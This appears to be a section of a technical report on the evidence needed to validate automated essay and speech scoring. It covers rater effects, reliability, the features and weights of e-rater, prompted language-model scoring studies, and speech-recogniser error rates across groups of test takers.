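Rater effects are typical errors that raters make. A severe rater gives lower scores than colleagues do for the same work. A rater with central tendency avoids the ends of the scale. Halo occurs when a rater's opinion of one answer, or of one quality in it, affects the scores for other answers or qualities.

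Central tendency can make agreement look better than it is. If two raters each give 80 per cent of essays a 3 and the rest a 4, without reading any of them, they will give the same score 68 per cent of the time (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2). QWK would be about zero, because their scores carry no information about the essays. ETS therefore warns that simple rules about what counts as high agreement do not mean the same thing on every test.

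To limit halo, ETS recommends assigning responses to raters at random and limiting how many responses from one test taker each rater scores. This prevents a strong first essay from raising the score for the second. It doesn't prevent halo within a single essay, because one rater normally gives all the analytic scores.

Many testing programmes estimate severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which treats each score as the result of several influences on a common scale:

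ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a response gets score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gets the next score down. θ is the test taker's ability, δ the difficulty of the task, α the severity of the rater and τₖ the difficulty of the step up to score k. Suppose θ is 1, δ is 0 and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of .5. With an average rater, whose severity is 0, the right-hand side is .5, so a response that gets either a 3 or a 4 will get the 4 about 62 per cent of the time. With a severe rater, whose α is .8, the figure drops to 43 per cent. Once α has been estimated for every rater, the testing body can adjust the scores for severity. To make these estimates possible, raters must score some of the same responses, or at least work by the same test takers.

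The model can also reveal central tendency if it estimates the steps separately for each rater, since the steps to extreme scores will look unusually hard for a rater who avoids those scores. Halo is harder to identify because people who write grammatical sentences often organise their writing well too.

Raters who are equally severe can still judge in different ways. Bogorevich (2018) had five American and five Russian teachers of English score the same 12 recordings with a TOEFL speaking rubric. A many-facet Rasch analysis found no difference in severity between the two groups, although a study this small could have missed a modest one. But when the teachers described their thinking aloud, they showed several different rating patterns.

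Generalisability models divide the variation in scores into parts that come from test takers, tasks, raters and combinations of these, such as when a test taker does unusually well on one topic. A testing body can use the results to work out whether its money would be better spent on a second rater or a second task.

### What a second rating adds

The reliability of a score is the proportion of its variation that reflects real differences between responses rather than rater error. If one rating has a reliability of .70, error accounts for the other .30. Averaging two independent ratings halves the error to .15, which raises the reliability to .70 / (.70 + .15), or about .82. Averaging four cuts the error to .075 and gives .70 / .775, or about .90. The third and fourth ratings together add only .08, compared with .12 for the second alone, and cost twice as much.

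Unreliable human ratings make a scoring engine look less accurate than it is. If a single rating has a reliability of .70, even an engine that gave every response its exact true score would produce scores that correlate only about .84 (the square root of .70) with that rating. The correlation would be about .91 with the average of two ratings and .95 with the average of four. Better engines may therefore look no better than mediocre ones unless the testing body pays for extra ratings or uses a statistic such as PRMSE, which estimates how well the engine predicts the true score.

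These calculations assume that raters' errors are independent, and they apply to only one response. A reliability of .90 for the scores on Ana's essay about cars does not show whether she would write as well about housing, and hiring more raters for the same essay would not help.

### What raters do with a rubric

One way to find out whether raters follow a rubric is to have them think aloud while they score. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, did this with four experienced raters of an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. The raters gave each text separate scores from 0 to 5 for task fulfilment, presentation, cohesion and grammar. They scored 24 texts in the normal way and then another 24 while thinking aloud.

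Correlations between pairs of raters ran from .71 to .91, and 89 per cent of the 3,747 comments they made while scoring referred to features in the rubric. But the raters had difficulty when the rubric did not settle a case. In one task, candidates had to describe a house they would like to win in a competition, and two argued instead that they deserved to win it. For task fulfilment, one rater gave both texts a 1. Another gave the first a 2 and the second a 3, partly because the second was longer. A third had no complaint about the relevance of either text, and the fourth objected only to the second. The raters' training had explicitly covered relevance and encouraged them to be tolerant.

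In another case a rater felt that a short text had too few ideas to deserve a 4, although it seemed to match the description of one. The rubric did not mention the quantity of ideas, so after much hesitation she lowered the score for presentation because of a couple of spelling errors. Lumley concluded that raters form an impression and then use the rubric to justify a score. The 89 per cent figure is therefore less impressive than it looks, because training teaches raters to explain themselves in the rubric's terms. A language model's written reasons for a score have the same weakness. Lumley chose texts whose earlier scores looked odd in a many-facet Rasch analysis, so such conflicts are probably rarer in ordinary scoring.

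If most raters mark down short texts as this one did, a developer will find no reason in the rubric for the weight the engine gives to length. Before treating this weight as a fault in the engine, a testing body would have to decide whether the amount a person writes is part of the construct and, if it is, add it to the rubric.

Other think-aloud studies suggest that raters' attention depends on both the rater and the essay. In *Decision Making while Rating ESL/EFL Writing Tasks*, seven experienced raters, all native English speakers, each scored 40 TOEFL essays. They made much the same kinds of decisions, in similar proportions, as a group of specialists in teaching English as a second or foreign language. *Do experience and text quality matter for raters' decision-making behaviors?*, a study of 28 raters at Turkish universities, found that essay quality affected how raters worked more than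 their experience did. Training can make raters more alike, but they will still face different problems when scoring weak and strong essays.

### Agreement by type of question

Raters agree most on questions that require the least judgement. An examiner can mark a one-word answer by matching it to the mark scheme, but has to judge an essay's meaning, structure and accuracy against a description. In *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, Bramley (2008) compared a large number of exam questions and found higher agreement on objective questions than on those with points-based or levels-based mark schemes. A report for Ofqual, *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (2013), found higher agreement on questions worth fewer marks.

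The largest body of evidence comes from the seeds in English school exams. Rhead and colleagues collected about 16.4 million marking events from the summer of 2017, nearly all of them seeds, across 453 exam components. They used the gaps between examiners' marks and the definitive marks set by senior examiners to estimate how likely a candidate was to receive the definitive grade for a whole qualification. The probability ranged from .96 for one mathematics qualification to .52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, candidates had a better than 95 per cent chance of receiving the definitive grade or an adjacent one.

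Rhead and colleagues reviewed studies from other countries that reported exact agreement of 46 to 75 per cent on questions worth six marks, and English examiners fell broadly within that range. Low agreement on essays therefore seems to come more from the task than from how one country manages its examiners. Similarly, Pinot de Moira (2013), in *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability*, found that most of the variation in reliability came from the peculiarities of individual responses, so better wording of the mark scheme could improve reliability only a little.

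These figures can make marking look less or more consistent than it is. Exam boards record only one definitive mark for each seed, although an essay may have several defensible ones, so the method counts some reasonable marks as errors. But a board could raise its figures by choosing seeds that are easy to mark, and an examiner who sees a seed again may remember its definitive mark. The figures are also hard for outsiders to follow over time. Sherwood complains in *Exam marking consistency* that Ofqual has published the probabilities by subject only once, in November 2018.

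This pattern is inconvenient for machine scoring because human scores are the least reliable standard for long essays, where a machine could save the most work. They are a reliable standard for short factual answers, but those are also the cheapest for people to mark.

### When raters agree on a narrow reading

Suppose the panel for the essay on banning cars cares mostly about organisation and gives a 5 to a fluent, orderly essay full of invented statistics. Trainers then use this essay as an exemplar, and a candidate rater who gives it a 3 because the evidence is made up loses marks on the qualifying test. Raters who pass will give such essays 5s, and their scores on the seeds will look accurate. Two of them will agree closely, and the average of four will have a reliability of about .90, even though nobody has scored the quality of the evidence.

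The monitoring data would not reveal the mistake, because every check compares raters with the panel or with other people trained on the panel's materials. Rater models such as the many-facet Rasch model would not detect it either, because an error that all raters share produces no differences between them.

Selecting raters for agreement may further narrow how essays are read. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, a summary of several studies, found that raters with different levels of agreement considered different aspects of the essays. A programme that dismisses raters with low agreement will remove some careless raters, but it may also remove those who noticed something the others missed.

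Writing researchers disagree about whether agreement between raters comes at the expense of thoughtful reading. Lumley describes Davida Charney's 1984 argument that raters have to read quickly and superficially to agree, and that thoughtful reading lowers reliability. In 1993, Brian Huot found evidence that this was not necessarily so, since raters in his study reacted to essays in varied ways and discussed a wide range of topics. Huot had originally worried that a true rating might give way to a merely reliable one, and Lumley thought this worry was more justified than Huot had realised.

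Agreement between raters is only one of eight kinds of evidence that Bennett and Zhang require before a testing body uses human ratings as the standard for a scoring engine. The others include evidence that the rubric captures the whole construct, that raters' thinking follows the rubric, that raters score atypical responses accurately, and that the ratings predict performance on other tasks and relate to other measures of the ability. All of this evidence must hold for the important groups of test takers.

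A testing body could also ask outside readers, such as university lecturers who have never seen the training materials, to read 200 essays slowly and rank them. If the lecturers consistently rank the essay with invented statistics below plainer essays to which the raters gave lower scores, the rubric or the panel's reading of it is probably at fault. The testing body should correct the fault and have the training essays rescored before it trains an engine on them.

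## Evidence from the design of essay-scoring models

Once a testing body has reliable human scores, it can learn a good deal from how developers built the engine, before comparing machine scores with raters' scores. Agreement alone would be weak evidence of validity. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, concede that a program that looked only at an essay's length could agree with raters almost as well as raters agree with each other, but would clearly not be valid.

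### What e-rater measures

The public description of ETS's e-rater is unusually full, but it covers version 2, from 2003, and ETS has revised the engine since. The first version calculated about 60 features of each essay and used regression to select the 8 to 12 that best predicted raters' scores on that question. What counted as good writing could therefore change from one question to the next. Version 2 uses the same small set of features for every question. Attali and Burstein found that a single formula for a whole testing programme performed about as well as separate formulas for each question, which suits a programme with one rubric.

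The program finds grammatical errors by learning from a large body of edited text which pairs of neighbouring words are common, then flagging pairs in an essay that are unexpectedly rare. It counts errors of grammar, usage, mechanics and style separately, adds one to each count, divides by the number of words and takes a logarithm. Because the program adds one, error-free essays of 150 and 300 words get rates of 1/150 and 1/300 before the logarithm, so the longer essay appears to have fewer errors per word.

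For organisation, the program labels stretches of text as introduction, thesis, main idea, supporting idea or conclusion. The feature measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph plan, with an introduction, three main points that each have support, and a conclusion. A fourth main point adds nothing to the score. Development is the average length of the labelled parts. Ana's essay on banning cars could lose marks for organisation if she answered one serious objection at length instead of making three points. The program would count invented statistics as support, just as it does real ones.

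The program measures content by comparing the essay's vocabulary with that of training essays at each score level. One feature records the score level whose vocabulary is most similar to the essay's, and another records how similar the essay's vocabulary is to that of the highest-scoring essays.

Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, asked two committees of five writing experts to compare the 12 features in one version of an essay-scoring model, including essay length, with the rubrics of NAEP, the American national survey of school achievement.

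| What e-rater measures | Quality it stands for | The experts' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates for grammar, usage, mechanics and style | Command of written English | Misses personal voice, figurative language and deliberate repetition |
| Match to a five-paragraph plan; average length of each part | Organisation and development | Accepts only one structure; takes no explicit account of cohesion |
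| Similarity to the vocabulary of scored essays | Treatment of the topic | More explicit here than in the rubric |
| Rarity, length and repetition of words | Word choice | A harder word is not always a better one |
| Number of words | Nothing explicit in the rubric | The engine measures it, but the rubric does not mention it |

The experts also thought the rubrics neglected audience and the quality of ideas. A review like this is therefore useful even to a programme that never adopts the engine.

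### How regression sets the weights

An e-rater score is a weighted average of the features, each converted to a common scale. The program then rescales the results so that their mean and spread match those of a human rater. Attali and Burstein point out that plain regression scores vary less than human scores, and that leaving them that way would generally raise agreement with human raters. A developer who tuned the engine for agreement alone would give too few high and low scores.

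The weights usually come from regression on human scores, which can give little weight to a quality that is central to good writing if the engine measures it badly. The effect is stronger when writers who are good at one aspect of writing tend to be good at the others.

Suppose raters give development a weight of .7 and conventions, such as grammar and spelling, a weight of .3. Both abilities have a variance of 1 across test takers, and they correlate at .5. The engine measures development with a reliability of .4 and conventions with a reliability of .9. A feature's correlation with the ability it measures is the square root of its reliability, so the correlations are about .63 for development and .95 for conventions.

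The calculation takes three steps:

1. Development has a covariance of .7 + .3 × .5 = .85 with the raters' score, and conventions has .3 + .7 × .5 = .65.
2. The imperfect features capture only part of this, .63 × .85 = .54 and .95 × .65 = .62. The features correlate with each other at .63 × .95 × .5 = .30.
3. The regression weight for development is (.54 − .30 × .62) / (1 − .30²), or about .39. For conventions it is (.62 − .30 × .54) / (1 − .30²), or about .50.

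Conventions now counts for more than development, although raters care more than twice as much about development. The order reverses here because development is poorly measured and the two abilities are correlated, so an accurate measure of conventions also helps predict how well someone develops ideas. If the abilities were unrelated, the weights would be about .44 for development and .28 for conventions.

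For some writers, the engine's score is a poor guide to the raters' score. If a student is one standard deviation above average in development and one below in conventions, raters would put the essay .4 above the mean (.7 − .3), while the engine would on average put it about .23 below. For a student with the opposite profile, who writes clean sentences but has little to say, raters would put the essay .4 below the mean and the engine would on average put it about .23 above. Overall agreement would hardly reveal this, since most students' skills are not so uneven.

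A developer could impose weights in the ratio .7 to .3, but the correlation between the engine's scores and the raters' scores would fall from about .81 to .75. Measuring development more reliably would work much better. If both features had a reliability of .9, regression would give weights of about .66 and .32, close to what the raters intended, and the correlation would rise to about .96.

### Asking experts for the weights

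The two committees also set their own weights. Members first weighted five broad dimensions without knowing how e-rater measured them, then revised the weights once they knew. Only the first committee saw the engine's weights before the final round. The essays in Ben-Simon and Bennett's study came from 1,255 eighth-grade students, who each answered one informative and one persuasive question. The table gives average percentages for the informative essay.

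| Dimension | Committee 1, first | Committee 2, first | Committee 1, final | Committee 2, final | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style | 13 | 16 | 25 | 23 | 43 |
| Organisation and development | 37 | 36 | 24 | 29 | 14 |
| Topical vocabulary | 28 | 35 | 19 | 40 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 11 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Length | 11 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 30 |

The committees' initial weights were similar to one another but far from the engine's. Regression does not explain all of the gap, because it set only the weights other than length. Developers set the weight for length by hand at a default of 30 per cent, which was then a common way to stop length from dominating.

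Once the experts learned how e-rater measured organisation, both committees lowered the weight for organisation and raised the weight for grammar. They were discounting a quality that the engine measures badly, as regression does. On length, the first committee moved towards e-rater's weight and the second moved away from it. Experts' approval of the engine's weights is weaker evidence if they have already seen those weights, since seeing them may have influenced their judgement.

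Scores built on the second committee's weights correlated .59 with a rater's scores on the informative essay, compared with .67 for the engine's usual weights and .66 for the first committee's. The 40 per cent weight on topical vocabulary may be part of the reason. Attali and Burstein found that most e-rater features were moderately consistent from one essay to another by the same student, but the two vocabulary features were hardly consistent at all. Nobody had told the committee about this inconsistency. An expert review of weights ought to include the reliability of each feature, because a heavy weight on a noisy feature adds noise to the score.

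The weight a model gives to essay length can understate how strongly length influences the scores. The first committee gave length a weight of 19 per cent, compared with the engine's 30, yet the committee's scores correlated more highly with length (.87 against .81). The committee gave more weight to organisation and development, which increased the influence of length because the number of parts in an essay multiplied by their average length is roughly the number of words. A single rater's scores correlated only .57 with length. A testing body that wants to limit the influence of length should therefore check this correlation as well as the weight.

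Changing the weights of an engine's features cannot make up for qualities that the features do not measure. Ben-Simon and Bennett returned to each committee 60 essays per question on which the engine, using that committee's weights, differed from the rater by two to four points. The experts did not know which score was which. In three of the four sets, their own verdicts correlated .80 or more with the rater's scores and .52 or less with the engine's. Their reasons mostly concerned content and organisation, and some of the essays that the engine had overrated merely restated the question. The sets contained only the engine's worst disagreements with the rater, so the correlations reveal little about ordinary essays, but the experts' reasons show that the engine is weak on content and organisation. Ben-Simon and Bennett suggest starting from the statistical weights and letting experts adjust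 them only somewhat. That is sensible for an engine with weak features, though improving the features would help more.

### The training sample

Feature-based engines and fine-tuned models both depend on their training essays. Susan Lottridge, Chris Ormerod and Amir Jafari describe the usual procedure in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023). Developers collect responses that represent the test's population and conditions, obtain careful human scores with at least two independent readings, and split the essays into a training set and a held-out set used only to evaluate the final model.

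A representative sample may contain very few essays at the extremes. Ben-Simon and Bennett drew 226 of their 250 training students in proportion to the actual scores and added 24 from the two ends. Adding extreme essays helps in training but would distort an evaluation, so the held-out set should keep the natural proportions. The conditions under which training essays are written also matter, because essays from a trial that did not count towards a grade will probably be shorter and more careless than those of applicants who need a score of 4.

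The essays used to train a scoring engine should be independent of those used to test it. If Ana wrote two essays, both belong in the same set, because otherwise the engine will learn her habits in training and its test results will overstate its accuracy. Developers who try ten versions of a model and choose the one that does best on the held-out essays can no longer use those essays as a fair test, so they need a separate set for choosing between versions.

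Some features, such as e-rater's vocabulary comparison, are themselves built from scored essays. If a developer uses the same essays to build this feature and to set the weights, each essay is compared partly with itself. The feature will then look more useful than it will be on new essays, and regression may overweight it. Using separate essays to build features, set weights and evaluate the result removes the problem but requires more human scoring. Ben-Simon and Bennett used one sample both to build the comparison and to set the weights.

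Wood, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring*, ask developers to tell the public how they collected the training data, how raters scored it and how they trained the engine. The validity argument depends much more on this record for a neural engine than for a feature-based engine, where the record supplements a list of features and weights.

### What remains with a fine-tuned model

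A fine-tuned model has no list of named features, so experts cannot ask why length has 30 per cent of the weight, and the developer cannot set a weight to zero when its sign makes no sense. A committee could judge in a day how well e-rater's features cover the construct, but it cannot judge a fine-tuned model's coverage from its design.

A testing body can check some design decisions before training begins, including how much text the model can take in. The standard BERT model accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 400 words of ordinary prose. Unless the developer splits longer essays or chooses another model, text past that limit does not affect the score. Misspelled words often break into more pieces, so a weak speller may reach the limit sooner than a good speller who writes the same number of words.

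Designers must also choose which scores a model predicts. A model trained on a single overall score may rely on anything that predicts it, whereas one trained on separate scores for organisation, evidence and conventions must at least distinguish between them, provided the raters did. The amount of training data also matters. Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari compared models on the organisation scores of two school essays. With 1,500 training essays, BERT did about as well as an older feature-based model, and it moved ahead as the sample grew because the older model did not improve with more essays. A programme with a few hundred scored essays may therefore gain no accuracy from BERT while losing the older model's visible features.

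Developers can also combine the two approaches by feeding hand-built features into the neural model. On a public set of eight essay questions, the combined model did better than BERT alone, but its neural part remained just as opaque.

Explanations produced after training are the most direct substitute for the lost features. LIME repeatedly deletes words from an essay, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula that estimates each word's influence. Integrated gradients calculates each word's influence from the network's internal calculations. Lottridge, Ormerod and Jafari cite a trial that used both methods to highlight words in messages that might signal a student in crisis. Agreement between either method and human annotators was lower than agreement among the annotators. These methods suit that task because a few words can reveal a crisis. They would tell a testing body less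 about the quality of an essay's argument, which depends on how its paragraphs fit together.

### Prompts as design decisions

A developer who uses a prompted model writes instructions instead of choosing features and fitting weights. The developer should record the model, the wording of the prompt, any scored examples, whether the model gives one score or one per trait, and the rule that turns its reply into a reported score.

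Including a rubric in the prompt does not show that the model applies it. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B score 12,100 TOEFL essays with the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word summary, or only an instruction to use a scale from 0 to 5. For three of the models, either rubric gave better agreement with experts than none, but the full version beat the summary by less than .01 in quadratic weighted kappa or not at all. Gemini agreed best with the experts without a rubric, because it gave higher scores as the rubric grew longer.

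The experiment could not have detected every effect of a detailed rubric. The expert scores were available only as low, medium and high, so Yoshida converted the models' scores to the same levels, with both 4 and 5 counting as high. A description that helped a model tell a 4 from a 5 would not have changed the results. Gemini's decline does not prove that it judged essays worse, because QWK also falls when a scorer ranks essays well but is too generous, and a developer with some human scores could correct for that. Agreement was only around .6, but these were mostly small, cheap models from 2024, so the figure is of little use for judging the strongest models of 2026. The finding about wording is more likely to apply to newer models. If 297 words of the official rubric can be removed without changing agreement, their presence in a prompt is weak evidence that they influence the scores.

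The record should also include the prompt's exact wording. Yoshida's published template tells the model that it can refer to experts' sample ratings but contains none. This may have done no harm, but a reviewer would need the full prompt to raise the question. Scored examples in a prompt work much as exemplars do for human raters, so a developer has to choose them as carefully and should keep them out of the evaluation set.

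Version control is difficult. Yoshida identifies the Claude and GPT models by dated releases but gives only a product name for Gemini, the model with the odd result, so someone trying to repeat the experiment could not be sure of using the same system. A testing body can keep its own copy of a model with downloadable weights. With a hosted model, it depends on the supplier and needs to recheck its validated prompts on each new release.

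### Scoring trait by trait and step by step

A developer can ask a language model to judge each trait instead of giving one overall score, ideally in separate requests so that one judgement does not influence the next. The trait scores must then be combined, which raises the weighting problem again. Regression on human scores will favour the traits the model judges most reliably, while fixed weights from the rubric will give even the least reliable judgements their full weight. The better the model judges development, the less this choice matters. If their judgements of development are good, language models have an advantage over e-rater, which counts words per part instead.

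Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSCORE*, make the model collect evidence before it scores. The first request asks it to find the elements that the rubric mentions and enter them in a fixed form. For a science question, the form records whether the answer draws a valid conclusion and how many improvements to the experiment it suggests. The second request supplies the form, the answer and the rubric, and asks for a score. Wang and colleagues compared this method with a single request on 4,871 short school answers and 1,785 longer essays from a public competition. The table gives QWK with human scores for one request, then for two.

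| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | .70 → .72 | .53 → .50 | .15 → .26 |
| Biology answers | .68 → .74 | .70 → .66 | .09 → .06 |
| English answers | .54 → .63 | .42 → .49 | .35 → .45 |
| Essays | .25 → .34 | .43 → .58 | .14 → .19 |

Agreement rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all six for English answers and essays. The biology question mostly required counting correct elements, which the larger models could already do in one step. Even the best agreement for essays, .58, is well below the .72 between two human raters on the same question.

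The intermediate form is more interesting for a validity argument than the gain in agreement, because people can check it. Trained annotators marked the elements in a fifth of the science and biology answers. The model was right about the conclusion 90 per cent of the time and counted the improvements to the experimental design correctly in 72 per cent of answers. Wang and colleagues report no such check for the essays, where the elements are harder to define and the method helped most consistently.

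The score may also depend on something not recorded in the form, because the second request includes the original answer and allows the model to correct the form. This freedom is unnecessary for the science question, whose rubric gives one point for a valid conclusion and one for each of up to two improvements. Ordinary code could add these points, and a reviewer would then know exactly how the evidence led to the score. Essay rubrics rarely reduce to addition, so the gap between the recorded evidence and the score will remain for essays.

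### Whether classroom scoring needs less evidence

Much machine scoring happens in classrooms, where a score on a practice draft has few consequences. Wood and colleagues ask developers to take the stakes into account, and they accept that a machine may score alone in low-stakes tests and feedback tools. One could go further and argue that a classroom engine needs no explicit evidence about the construct if its scores usually match a teacher's. A student would get quick, roughly correct feedback, and the teacher, who knows the student and can read the draft, could overrule a bad score. An error on one practice draft would also soon stop mattering.

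This is a good argument for tolerating random errors but a much weaker one for tolerating systematic errors, because classroom scores are meant to change how students write. A pupil may revise six drafts to raise a score from the same engine that scores a university applicant once. Attali and Burstein describe one such classroom service, Criterion, in which e-rater scores the essays and related programs comment on errors and structure. A pupil who drops the conclusion would lose credit for organisation, and one who adds a fourth point would gain none. After a year of this, pupils may believe that good writing means a five-paragraph essay. Wood and colleagues quote a similar worry that engines relying mainly on word count might encourage students to write more at the expense of better qualities.

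Teachers are also a weaker safeguard than the argument requires. Schools buy these tools partly because teachers lack the time to read every draft, so many scores will reach pupils before any teacher has seen them. A classroom tool can reasonably do without large agreement studies and repeated trials, but its developer can easily list what the engine measures and ignores, and a teacher with that list can tell pupils when to disregard the score.

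## Evidence from the design of speech-scoring systems

An engine that scores typed essays works on the exact words the student wrote, but a speech-scoring engine starts from a recording. In most designs, other software has to transcribe the recording before the engine can measure vocabulary, grammar or content. The testing body therefore has to show not only what the engine measures but how accurately the software measures each quality for different groups of test takers.

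### From recording to score

Suppose Ana has 45 seconds to say whether cities should ban cars. The system first checks the recording for silence, noise or missing sound. A speech recogniser then transcribes her words and records when each one starts and ends. The system uses those times to calculate measures of fluency, such as words per second and the length of pauses. It compares Ana's vowels and consonants with a statistical model of how they usually sound, and it measures prosody, the stress, rhythm and melody of her speech. It uses the transcript to measure vocabulary, grammar and content. Finally, a scoring model combines the measurements, usually with weights from a regression that predicts raters' scores.

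| Stage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Audio check | A noisy recording passes, or the system rejects a quiet speaker |
| Speech recognition | The transcript has wrong, missing or invented words |
| Fluency | A pause to think counts the same as a struggle for words |
| Pronunciation and prosody | An unfamiliar but clear accent counts as an error |
| Vocabulary and grammar | The transcript hides real mistakes or contains new ones |
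| Content | A good idea in unexpected words earns nothing |
| Scoring model | Qualities that the system measures badly get little weight |

The system in *A three-stage approach to the automated scoring of spontaneous spoken responses* (Higgins, Xi and colleagues, 2011) first filters out responses that ETS's SpeechRater cannot score, then scores the rest, and finally adds up the scores across tasks and estimates the error in the total.

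### When the system knows the expected words

Speech recognition is much easier when candidates have to say particular words. Pearson's *Versant English Test* (2022) is a 15-minute automated test for employers, universities and government agencies, and most of its roughly 63 questions work this way. Candidates read sentences aloud, repeat sentences they hear and put jumbled phrases in order. For "in / bed / stay", the software mainly has to check whether the candidate said "stay in bed". It also measures how quickly the candidate starts, how fast they speak, where they pause and how they pronounce each sound. Content and manner of speaking each make up half of the overall score. The test also includes two open questions about opinions, but the system does not score the answers.

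These tasks cannot show whether someone can build an argument, and Pearson does not claim that they do. It defines the construct as "facility" with spoken English, meaning the ability to understand everyday speech and reply intelligibly at a conversational pace. It deliberately leaves out the social and rhetorical aspects of communication so that scores depend less on general knowledge or familiarity with a culture.

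Pearson defends sentence repetition against the objection that it tests memory. It argues that a person has to recognise the words to repeat more than about seven syllables, and that people who know English well remember a phrase such as "the really big apple tree" as one unit. It adds that native speakers' scores would vary more if memory mattered much, but nearly all of them score high. This last point is weak because memory might matter only for learners, who cannot yet group the words and have to remember them one by one. Comparing learners with similar English but different memory spans would be a better test.

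The definition of the construct has also changed. The 2022 document describes good pronunciation as "native-like", while Pearson (2024), which describes a newer Versant test of speaking and listening, defines it as producing clear and understandable sounds. Under the newer definition, a strong accent is no longer a fault if everyone can follow it. This change needs new backing, because a measure of distance from native speech would still penalise that accent.

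The newer test also scores opinions and reduces the weight of manner to 25 per cent. For opinions and retold stories, the software looks for a large set of expected words and phrases and weights each by how closely its meaning relates to the question. This rewards relevant vocabulary, but the method does not check whether a candidate's reason supports the opinion.

Pearson compared machine and human scores for 260 adults and found correlations of .98 for listening, .88 for speaking and .85 for manner. The human scores relied on human transcriptions, so the .98 is mostly evidence that the recogniser found the right words, and much weaker evidence that finding those words is a good way to judge an answer. Pearson also chose people who had answered in good faith, and 26 of them were native speakers, who averaged 87 out of 90. Including people at the top of the scale tends to raise a correlation.

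### Spontaneous speech and SpeechRater

In the TOEFL speaking section, candidates answer in their own words, which can't be listed in advance. Zechner and Bejar (2006), in *Towards Automatic Scoring of Non-Native Spontaneous Speech*, investigated whether machines could score such answers, since earlier automated tests of spoken English had not used such complex questions. Spontaneous tasks can support a broader claim than Versant's because the answers show whether candidates can choose their words and organise their ideas, but the machine's scores support that claim only if the engine measures those abilities.

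ETS used the first operational version of its SpeechRater engine for TOEFL Practice Online, a paid practice test. Most of the engine's features concerned fluency. Test developers chose them partly for their correlation with raters' scores and partly for how much of the construct they covered, and a regression combined them. Xi, Higgins and colleagues (2008), in *Automated Scoring of Spontaneous Speech Using SpeechRater v1.0*, reported the validation work, which considered the construct and the intended use of the scores as well as agreement with human raters. Zechner, Higgins and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic Scoring of Non-Native Spontaneous Speech in Tests of Spoken English*, tested the engine on answers from the practice test and from a field study that preceded the TOEFL iBT.

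On single answers from the practice test, the engine gave exactly the same score as a rater 57.8 per cent of the time, and a second rater did so 57.2 per cent of the time. But on totals over six answers, the engine's scores correlated only .57 with a rater's, while two raters' scores correlated .74. The most likely reason is that raters' random errors partly cancel out over six answers, whereas a quality the engine does not measure is missing from all six scores. A testing body that checked only single answers would have concluded that the engine was as good as a human rater.

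Zechner and colleagues judged the correlation of .57 good enough for low-stakes practice, and they expected to add better measures of vocabulary, grammar and content as speech recognition improved. Limiting the scores to practice was sensible, because a misleading score there may lead to a few evenings of unnecessary study, whereas on the TOEFL it may lose someone a university place.

ETS widened the coverage of its SpeechRater engine. Chen and Zechner (2011), in *Computing and Evaluating Syntactic Complexity Features for Automated Scoring*, worked on measures of how complex a speaker's sentences are. *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with features for prosody, vocabulary, grammar, content and the organisation of the answer. In 2019 ETS began combining the engine's scores with a human rater's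 on the real test. Many of the added features depend on the speech recogniser's transcript, so they also made the engine more dependent on the recogniser.

### Recogniser error

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate. A person transcribes the recording, and software then lines up the two transcripts and counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). If the speaker said N words, then

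word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose Ana says "I think um cities should ban old cars" and the recogniser returns "I think city should ban all the cars".

| Ana | I | think | um | cities | should | ban | old | – | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | I | think | – | city | should | ban | all | the | cars |
| Error | | | D | S | | | S | I | |

If a test taker says eight words and the transcript has four errors, one of them an insertion, the word error rate is 4/8, or .50. This rate can exceed 1 because insertions count as errors but not as words. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, therefore prefers the match error rate, which adds insertions to the denominator and here gives 4/9, or .44.

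Neither figure shows what happens to Ana's score. Both versions have eight words, so her speaking rate does not change, and a content measure that checks for "ban" and "cars" finds both words. But the transcript contains a grammatical mistake she did not make, "city should ban". It also leaves out the "um", so an engine that counts hesitations in the text will overestimate her fluency.

McGuire tested five commercial or open speech recognisers on recordings of 24 English learners, four for each of six first languages, who each read 100 simple sentences. The match error rate for OpenAI's Whisper, roughly the share of words it got wrong, was .007 for four American speakers, .021 for speakers of Hindi, .053 for speakers of Chinese and .124 for speakers of Vietnamese. With so few people in each group, the gaps may partly reflect how well these particular learners spoke English.

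The best of the five recognisers had an error rate of 6.3 per cent on a freely told story, close to the 5.8 per cent that McGuire cites as a benchmark for human transcribers. A low average rate can still hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose two candidates each make four grammatical mistakes per 100 words, and a third of recognition errors look like grammatical mistakes. If the recogniser gets 2 per cent of the first candidate's words wrong and 12 per cent of the second's, the engine will count about 4.7 mistakes per 100 words for the first and 8 for the second.

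Averages by first language can also mislead. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that one large Whisper model had a word error rate of 8.2 per cent for native speakers of English and 3.8 per cent for native speakers of Mandarin. The native English speakers in the recordings were disproportionately Black or Native American, so the comparison was partly between ethnic groups. With a newer model, Qwen3, the ratio of the two groups' error rates fell from 2.2 to 1.1.

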